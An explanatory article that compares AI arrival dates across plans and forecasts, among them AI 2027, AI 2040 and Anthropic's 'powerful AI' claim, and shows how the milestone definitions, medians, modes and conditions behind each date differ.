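# Comparing arrival dates across plans that define AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence differently

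## What a date in an AI plan refers to

A transition plan is a proposal for how a company, a government or the world should handle the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds humans. Companies, research groups and campaigners have published such plans, and many rely on a date. Three well-known dates look similar. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has the year of its forecast in its title. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has set itself a goal for March 2028.

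Each date refers to a different event. Anthropic's date is for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In *AI 2027*, the year 2027 covers everything from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, as Lifland and Kokotajlo recount in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI's month is for an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The OpenAI and *AI 2027* dates are a few months apart, but they refer to very different levels of capability, since the scenario reaches superintelligence before the month in which OpenAI hopes to have a supervised researcher.

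The difference matters because plans depend on the order of events. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve using AI more in safety work as it improves. Such a plan needs a period when AI is good enough to help and people can still check its output. The date of one event doesn't show how long that period lasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that a plan should not depend entirely on one date. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

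*AI 2027* is a forecast and states that it is not a recommendation. This comparison includes it because the same forecasters later wrote plans. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, shows its forecasts for the full automation of software engineering next to the timelines of the five plans in its later work, *AI 2040*.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Several definitions of advanced AI rest on a thought experiment about how much output would fall if either the people or the machines were removed. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) applies it to any sector of the economy, starting with farming. She estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines. Without people they would fall by 100%, because no combine harvester plants and reaps on its own. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are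 complements. Each makes the other more productive, so removing either one destroys output that depended on both.

The following notation, which is not Cotra's, helps distinguish her thresholds. B is a sector's output with both humans and machines, H is its output with humans alone, and M is its output with machines alone. In farming today, M is zero and H is less than a tenth of B.

- Adequacy is the point at which M first rises above zero. Machines can just barely keep the sector going by themselves, at whatever miserable pace.
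- Parity is the point at which M overtakes H. Losing the machines now hurts more than losing the people, although people may still do many important subtasks better.
- Supremacy is the point at which M overtakes B. Removing the people raises output.

Computers have reached supremacy in chess. Cotra writes that computers alone would crush teams of humans and computers at winning as many games as possible per dollar. A human with a computer partner can still draw against a computer, but only by deferring to the partner on every move.

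AI can be very useful without reaching adequacy or parity. Machines account for most of what a modern farm produces, yet they have not reached even adequacy. AI can likewise speed up a laboratory's work enormously while the laboratory still could not run without its staff. Cotra thought in April 2026 that this was still true of AI research, and that teams of agents left to themselves would probably get stuck, with progress halting within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might push the frontier forward a little over years. No company would hand over its research just to find out, so adequacy could be reached without anyone noticing. Parity will also be hard to observe, since a company is unlikely to dismiss its researchers as an experiment, and outsiders will have to estimate M and H from indirect evidence.

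Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives her six milestones. AI production means the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI systems need to exist and run. It includes robots, mining and manufacturing, which definitions based on cognitive tasks leave out.

### The milestones in rough order

The most detailed sequence is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of how AI progress might unfold. Cotra's research parity fits into that sequence fairly well.

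The first milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), is parity with humans in coding alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model, the exact condition is that AI coders, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power, would be as productive on their own as today's human coders without any AI. An older milestone from the *AI 2027* forecasts, the superhuman coder (SC), is somewhat stronger, requiring the productivity the company would have with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

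AI research parity extends the test from coding to all of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. It is reached when removing the AI would slow research more than removing all the humans would. Cotra has also used a stricter milestone, "full automation of AI R&D", at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary.

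The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a higher bar than parity, which compares the machines with a company's actual staff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Research taste, the ability to pick good directions and learn from experiments, distinguishes a SAR from an Automated Coder.

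Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The model defines it more exactly as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Anthropic's powerful AI is only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's list includes Nobel-level ability in most disciplines and control of laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

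Superintelligence (ASI), the last milestone, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the system and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The takeoff is the period from an early milestone, such as the Automated Coder, to superintelligence. In the project's simulations, the later part of the takeoff, from SAR to superintelligence, sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more computing power is available.

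### Where the order is in dispute

Part of this order follows from the definitions. The AI Futures Project requires a SAR to also qualify as an Automated Coder, so the Automated Coder can't arrive after the SAR. No such rule links the Automated Coder to research parity, so either could come first. AI might become indispensable to research as a whole while people remain better at some difficult kinds of code, or it might take over the coding and stay weak at everything else.

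Evidence from late 2026 gives some support to both possibilities. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's own figures for its agents, which succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching over training runs but only about 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Here AI is further along at a research chore than at a central piece of software engineering. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found weakness on the research side. They write that existing evidence shows AI can do software engineering relevant to AI research, but their test for the research organisation Epoch AI required agents to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments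 that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. That is an early result based on a single technique, and neither set of figures measures what would happen if the people left. Still, both make it unsafe to assume that "AI that codes" and "AI that does research" will arrive on the same date.

The gap between a SAR and TED-AI is also uncertain because a system could master AI research and know little of law or medicine. Mowshowitz expects the gap to close quickly, since a company would use its automated researchers to build better AI. The AI Futures Project's model also translates research ability into general ability, but the project calls that translation very rough.

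The term "superintelligence" is also used for different levels of capability. AISafety.info, an introductory site, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ranks it as by far the most demanding of the terms in use. Mowshowitz applies the word to a system that can fully automate AI research, which is at least two steps lower on the AI Futures Project's scale.

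Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed place in the order of milestones. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model already on the market, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. Informed people can read the same definition and disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, so a date for AGI means little unless its author specifies what the term means. The AI Futures Project has basically stopped using the term in its forecasts, except as a vague label for the whole set of milestones.

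### Median, mode and the early percentiles

Even when the event is clearly defined, "2028" can stand for several beliefs. Suppose a forecaster assigns the following invented probabilities to one milestone's possible arrival dates.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 32% |
| 2029 | 16% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031 | 8% | 68% |
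| 2032–2035 | 12% | 80% |
| 2036–2050 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her modal year, the most likely one, is 2028. Her median date, by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, is early 2030. Her 10% date, or 10th percentile, is the end of 2027. From this one forecast she could truthfully say "as soon as 2027", "most likely 2028" or "around 2030", and a newspaper could print any of the three. She gives 2028 only a 22% chance, and thinks the milestone is more than twice as likely to come after 2028 as by the end of that year.

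The mode precedes the median here because the distribution has a long right tail, meaning the milestone could arrive decades later than expected but only a little sooner. Real forecasts have the same shape. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his 10% date for the Automated Coder in mid-2027, his median in mid-2032 and his 90% date in 2085.

Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can make the forecast seem to change when it hasn't. The year in *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes coverage of the group's new model in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere for comparing the old mode with the new model's output at median parameter values. The same mistake with the invented forecaster would show a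 delay of about two years in a forecast that had not moved. The group's medians had also moved later, so the reported delay was partly real.

### Five questions for any date

Readers can compare two dates once they know, for each one, which event it refers to, how likely its author thinks that event is by then, what condition it depends on, when its author gave it, and whether it is an organisation's view or one person's.

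A date can also refer to an event other than the arrival of a capability. Mowshowitz lists several that people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. Any of these could come well after the capability that makes it possible.

The probability attached to a date depends mainly on whether the date is a forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the March 2028 target, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A goal states what a company is trying to do and implies no particular probability, and the same is true of a deadline in a policy proposal.

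The conditions attached to a forecast date often go unstated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that they had not made clear whether their earlier forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI down, and that some of them had assumed there would be none. They chose to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their November update likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for a pause. The two are consistent, because a pause would mean the date no longer applied, not that the forecast had been wrong.

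Forecasts also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, so two dates forecast a few months apart may differ only because the forecasters had seen different evidence. A group's forecast may also be the work of one member. The newspapers that mixed up mode and median also credited Kokotajlo with results that came from Lifland's parameters.

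The answers, set down with the date itself, make a record of five lines. Here is one for a date that Mowshowitz gives.

| Record | Mowshowitz's date |
|---|---|
| Event | Something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| Date | By the end of 2028 |
| Strength of the claim | Expected; its absence would be surprising but not shocking |
| Condition | Nobody acts to slow AI development |
| Said when, and by whom | 18 November 2026, by one person |

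The third line is the least precise. "Surprising but not shocking" might mean a 10% or a 25% chance that the milestone fails to arrive in time, and he gives no number for that date.

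## AI 2027 and AI 2040: several milestones from one group of forecasters

Mowshowitz gave one date for one event, but the members of the AI Futures Project forecast several milestones, differ from one another by years, and revise their numbers every few months. They also run a quantitative model and adjust its output before stating their personal views. Together they have forecast some AI milestone for nearly every year from 2027 to 2035, so anyone who quotes "the *AI 2027* team's date" has picked one of many, often without knowing it.

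### The dates inside the scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its successive AI agents. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by September. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending, in which superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

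All three milestones fall in one year because the scenario's takeoff is very fast. A later report that the group has "pushed back 2027" could refer to the automation of coding or to superintelligence, which may be years apart outside the scenario.

A scenario has to give every event a date, even when its authors are unsure. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They presented the final version as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like, and as one of many possible futures. Readers have to consult their forecasts to learn when they thought the events would probably happen.

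### What the forecasters expected in April 2025

The forecasts were later than the dates in the story. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". During the months of writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly improves AI, shifted from 2027 to 2028. The group kept the title because he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. He changed his median mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI will master a benchmark of research engineering and then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

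Lifland's own dates were later still. Two variants of the group's 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. He set his personal median at 2030 because the model might be flawed or incomplete, and because other approaches suggested longer timelines. He added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI. The group uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), so its medians for the two are the same.

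On the day of publication, then, all of these dates were correct:

| Date | Milestone | Statistic | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The scenario's milestones, up to superintelligence | Modal year | The authors' |
| 2027 and 2028 | Superhuman coder | Medians | Two variants of the model |
| 2028 | AGI | Median | Kokotajlo's |
| 2030 | Superhuman coder | Median | Lifland's |
| 2031 | AGI | Median | Lifland's |

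Even sympathetic accounts confuse the milestones. An interview summary, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, gives 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence when AI 2027 came out. The record he and his colleagues later compiled lists his median at that time as 2028, for AGI rather than superintelligence.

### The delay that newspapers reported

At the end of December 2025, the group released a new model of timelines and takeoff, which several newspapers presented as a retreat. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors now thought AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The article gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

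In late January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that listed press errors by type and named the outlets responsible for each. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had wrongly implied that the group was once confident about 2027, and the group has since added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* to make clearer that it never was. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old modal year with the new model's result at median parameters. The *Washington Post* had also compared the old modal year with medians that Kokotajlo had posted on social media.

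A result "at median parameters" can differ widely from the median result, though the two are easy to confuse. The model has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast AI is improving at research. A run at median parameters sets every input to its middle value and produces one date. Finding the median date takes thousands of runs with inputs drawn at random, and the median is the date by which half of those runs have reached the milestone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone has to wait for two obstacles, one after the other, and that each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each obstacle is one year, so a single run at median values gives two years. But the total wait is two years in only 36% of cases, eleven years in 48% and twenty years in 16%, so the true median is eleven years.

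The real model seems to have produced a gap of this kind. Lifland put his TED-AI median at January 2035 and said this was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, which implies a model date of about mid-2036. The newspapers' 2034 date was for superintelligence, a higher milestone that can't arrive before TED-AI in any single run. The two dates are consistent if 2034 came from the run at median parameters and mid-2036 came from the many random runs.

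The same four newspapers attributed Lifland's result to Kokotajlo because the group's website showed a run with Lifland's parameters by default, although it labelled them as his in the top left corner. Kokotajlo's forecasts were earlier, so the mistake made him appear to have changed his mind more than he had. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

Comparing each forecaster's medians with their own earlier ones shows how much the forecasts actually changed. The group treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, and the figures below follow the same convention.

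| Comparison | Spring 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper version, autonomous coding | 2027 | Early 2030s | 3 to 6 years |
| Lifland's median, automated coding | 2030 | Early to mid-2032 | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The second row slightly understates Lifland's change, because he had switched from the superhuman coder to the somewhat easier Automated Coder (AC). Even so, the newspapers reported a larger delay in coding automation than either forecaster's medians support. They were right about the direction, and comparing the group's old and new models would have given them a similar number. According to the AI Futures Project, the new model reached full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it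 assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. But this comparison is between models rather than the forecasters' own medians, and Lifland had never fully believed the old model. The group accepted some of the blame, since it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The widely reported delay of two or three years is small compared with the earlier shifts, which moved the forecasts decades closer. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The early entries need some caution because they don't all refer to the same event. Kokotajlo's 2018 entry is a guess at the median that would fit a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040. His November 2020 entry is a 50% chance of reaching a "point of no return"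 by 2030, and his 2023 entry is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. The AI Futures Project discloses these differences, but a graph of the series shows one line labelled AGI.

### The medians in 2026

The medians, which had been moving later, moved earlier in the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's near mid-2029 and Lifland's near mid-2033.

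Most of that change came from measurements of AI models' time horizons by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought the horizon was doubling about every five and a half months. After new models came out and METR revised its data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut that to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This second revision reflects his judgment of what the milestone requires, which time-horizon measurements can't settle.

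The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with him that summer, report the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research and development. His median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, so early 2029 at the latest. Brendan Halstead, who published personal forecasts for the first time, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model run with his parameters had given 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought those probabilities were too high.

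| Median | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Little changed |
| Lifland, AC | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Little changed |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | Early 2029 at the latest |
| Lifland, TED-AI | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | Little changed |

The method did change in August. The time horizon was hard to base a forecast on, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and it made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs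 for all three. They admit that they may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views when choosing, though they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

The two lead forecasters remained about four years apart on TED-AI, although they had access to the same model and data. Lifland explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project that most of their disagreement about coding beyond the model's parameters comes from intuition. Kokotajlo finds it natural that progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's instinct is that it will take longer. After coding, they disagree mainly about how quickly AI acquires research taste. When a reader of the August post pointed out that their predictions had not drawn closer as the dates approached, one of its authors agreed that this was somewhat concerning. A date cited from the group without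 the forecaster's name can therefore be off by four years.

### Forecasts for a world that does not slow down

Since August, the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials earlier implied that the dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays. The group now considers the conditional forecast more informative than a guess at how likely various slowdowns are.

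The decision makes the dates in the table above harder to compare. Someone who expects some chance of government intervention will give a later date for the real world than for a world without intervention. If a forecaster's April median allowed for that delay and the August median did not, part of the difference between them comes from the changed question. The group does not say how large that part is. It could matter for the August shifts because they are small. The much larger shift between January and April came before the decision, so it is not affected.

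The medians assume that no government or company acts to slow AI development, so they are likely to be too early as predictions of what will happen. How much too early depends on how large a slowdown policymakers expect. The medians are still a reasonable guide to how much time there is to act.

### Reality at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace

The group also compares actual progress with its scenario. It takes the quantities that *AI 2027* predicted, such as benchmark scores and computing power, works out how far each had moved by a given month relative to the scenario, and combines the results into a single pace. In April it used a figure of roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project estimated 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

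Dividing the time a milestone takes in the scenario by the relative pace of real progress gives the time it would actually take. The group calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both results fit a scenario in which that milestone comes around the end of 2026, some 20 months after publication, since those 20 months would take about 27 months at 75% and about 33 at 60%. A change of 15 percentage points in an uncertain estimate therefore moves the date by half a year. Kokotajlo gave the method only a little weight and moved his forecast one month earlier because of it.

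The group changed what it graded between the two gradings, so the rise from 65% to a range of 70 to 90% does not mean that AI sped up by that amount. It dropped some older predictions, about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and began to grade public and internal uses of AI in research separately. AI's prominence in public opinion, the group's largest miss, was one of the measures that pulled the average down. Public attention probably has little effect on how fast the technology improves, so a pace meant for forecasting might be more useful without that measure.

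A single percentage also doesn't show which parts of the scenario came true, since capabilities can advance at 80% of its pace while politics and security depart from it. The group thought its chapter for early 2026, about coding automation, was very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was more of a miss. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into one national effort, but as far as the group could tell, nothing of the kind had happened. The group had also written that OpenBrain would be secure against criminal hackers and insiders by then, and it doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves that rating.

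### The November forecast

The forecast dates changed sharply on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

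All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August he still argued for moving the model's coding dates later, as he had in 2025. A SAR also counts as an Automated Coder, so his new forecast implies automated coding in 2027 too. In April, his median for automated coding was mid-2030.

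The group used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the speedups that AI company staff report for their own work gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate for November, and a later median when the histories must also match a slower pace in May. Most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier, though staff may also overrate how much AI helps them. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and it warned of possible modelling errors that it considered unlikely to change the broad conclusion.

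Much of this depends on one report about one company. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts the report as some evidence about the automation of AI research, but not about the next step. A system that masters AI research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields, and METR did not study that. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. The first objection affects only the TED-AI odds, while the second weakens the case for both those odds and the SAR date. Mowshowitz agrees with the group's direction but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

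The update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", returns to the group's old modal year, but the group's medians are now earlier than they were when it published *AI 2027*. At that time, Lifland did not expect even a superhuman coder until 2030.

Its claim to be ahead of the scenario concerns one quantity, AI-driven acceleration, which is five months ahead of where *AI 2027* had it. Three months earlier it had found reality running behind, but the 70 to 90% figure behind that finding was an average over many quantities, so both could be true.

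Summaries of the new forecast have again changed it, this time by making its claims stronger. Tadepalli summarizes the 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", which replaces TED-AI with the next milestone and presents roughly even odds as a prediction. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the introduction to a podcast conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, Patel (2026) writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence "next year". A few paragraphs earlier, Patel describes Kokotajlo's view as a better than 50% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both statements can be true of Kokotajlo, who tends to have the group's earliest dates, but the second allows an extra year and describes something closer to TED-AI. The group's own odds are a better source for its forecast than these summaries.

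### Why the 2040 in *AI 2040* is not a forecast

In July 2026, between the April and August updates, six authors published the AI Futures Project's second scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", an account of what the authors think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for. The gap between the two titles therefore does not mean that the group moved its forecast for superintelligence back by thirteen years. In the scenario, the governments of the United States and China act decisively and delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

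News coverage explained the title *AI 2040* better than it had explained *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the essay as a proposal to delay superintelligence by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more open development, which would allow time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. During the delay, the scenario keeps AI at about the level of top human experts. The 2040 date therefore applies only to superintelligence, and TED-AI arrives years earlier even if the plan works.

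The 2030 date is closer to a forecast, though it is still part of a story. It was consistent with forecasts that spring, when Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about mid-2029. By November, it looked late by the forecasters' own estimates. If a SAR arrives in 2027, governments would have to act sooner than the plan assumed, and delaying superintelligence until 2040 would take more than a decade. The November update therefore proposes an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement.

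The plan's weakest assumption is that governments would act in time. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that the scenario appears to need American political leaders to accept, by 2028, the AI safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence, when most politicians do not connect AI with China policy in that way. The same reader thought a government that did accept it would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. The objection is about how likely the plan is to happen, and AI 2040 gives no probability for that. It doesn't show that 2040 is the wrong date, because 2040 is the group's goal.

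According to Patel's introduction, 2040 is also Erdil's median for full automation. Erdil expects slower progress, and this forecast is unrelated to Plan A.

### Records for the two plans

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* each have their own record. The middle column shows the group's November forecast because the dates in both scenarios predate its current views.

| Record | *AI 2027* | Forecast of November 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
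|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Superhuman coder, then SAR, then superintelligence | SAR; TED-AI | Superintelligence |
| Date | March 2027; by September 2027; by the end of 2027 | During 2027; before 2028 | 2040 |
| Strength of the claim | Modal year; AGI medians were 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) | SAR likely; TED-AI 35–65% | Recommendation, with no probability |
| Condition | Race ending for the last date; the forecasts behind it did not state clearly whether they allowed for a slowdown | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Decisive action by the US and Chinese governments; otherwise 2030 in the scenario |
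| Said when, and by whom | 3 April 2025, by five authors | 10 November 2026, by six authors | 9 July 2026, by six authors |

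## Anthropic: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027

Unlike most of the AI Futures Project's dates, Anthropic's best-known date for powerful AI has no median or percentage attached. Readers have to judge the strength of the claim by its verb, and Anthropic used two different verbs in March 2025.

### "Could" and "expect"

In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that, on current research trajectories, powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page introducing the submission, Anthropic wrote instead that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

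The first sentence gives only an early date at which powerful AI is a realistic possibility, not the date by which Anthropic thinks it is more likely than not to arrive. The invented forecaster of the first section, who gave her milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and had a median in 2030, could agree with it. The second sentence gives a central expectation. It implies that Anthropic thinks powerful AI will probably arrive in the stated window and would be surprised if it came much later. The web page's window is also narrower, since "early 2027" ends in the spring and "late 2026 or 2027" runs to December 2027.

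Events could prove the second sentence wrong by the summer of 2027. The first would not be wrong even if 2028 began without powerful AI, because Anthropic said only that it could arrive by then.

The web page attributes its expectation to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the essay is more cautious. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that there were also ways it could take much longer. He then set timing aside and assumed, for the sake of the essay, that it would come reasonably soon. Amodei may have held the firmer view by March 2025, but the essay is not evidence that he did.

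In the submission's introduction, Anthropic also wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029. This claim is stronger but has a later date. Together, the two claims imply that powerful AI is possible from late 2026 and close to certain by January 2029. A single year taken from the submission should therefore fall between those dates, though people usually quote the first.

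### How readers hear "could"

Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the problem with such wording in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his analysts had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they meant, Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed fixed meanings. "Probable", "we believe" and "we estimate" would all mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. He grouped "could" with "may" and "might", for things that are possible but to which the analyst can't attach odds. "We expect" fits best with "we believe", so on Kent's scale the web page's wording means a chance of roughly 75%, while "could" has no number.

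Readers infer a probability from "could" even when the writer gives none. In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that people use "can" for outcomes at the extreme end of a range, yet believe those outcomes are probable. For an arrival date, the extreme value is the earliest one. A careful speaker may say "could" because 2026 is at the edge of the range, and the audience may conclude that 2026 is the likely year.

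Some press coverage of Amodei's essays kept his caution. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* included both halves of his 2024 hedge, although it replaced "powerful AI" with "AGI", a term he dislikes. When he returned to the subject in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI "may" arrive in as little as one to two years. Anthropic's own web page was less cautious, changing the 2024 essay's "could" to "we expect".

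### What the definition requires

Anthropic has used two definitions of powerful AI. Amodei's 2024 essay lists six properties, and the 2025 submission lists four.

| Property | Amodei, 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines |
| Use of a computer | Everything a remote worker can do, with more skill than the most capable humans | Every interface a digital worker has, with no level of skill given |
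| Autonomy | Tasks of hours, days or weeks, in the way a smart employee would do them | Much the same |
| Physical world | Controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Much the same |
| Speed and number | Millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Not listed |
| Teamwork | Copies work separately or together, as people do | Not listed |

The shorter list is easier to satisfy because it drops two properties, requires AI only to match Nobel winners rather than surpass them, and omits better-than-human skill at everything a person can do on a computer. It keeps Amodei's summary of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests that Anthropic still had large numbers of copies in mind. Amodei repeated his full list in January 2026, so his definition still differs slightly from the one in the company's letter to the government.

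Anthropic lowered the threshold again in a later policy page, written in or after June 2026. It said there that it expects systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners "in many fields", which could mean fewer than half of all fields.

### The properties against the evidence of 2026

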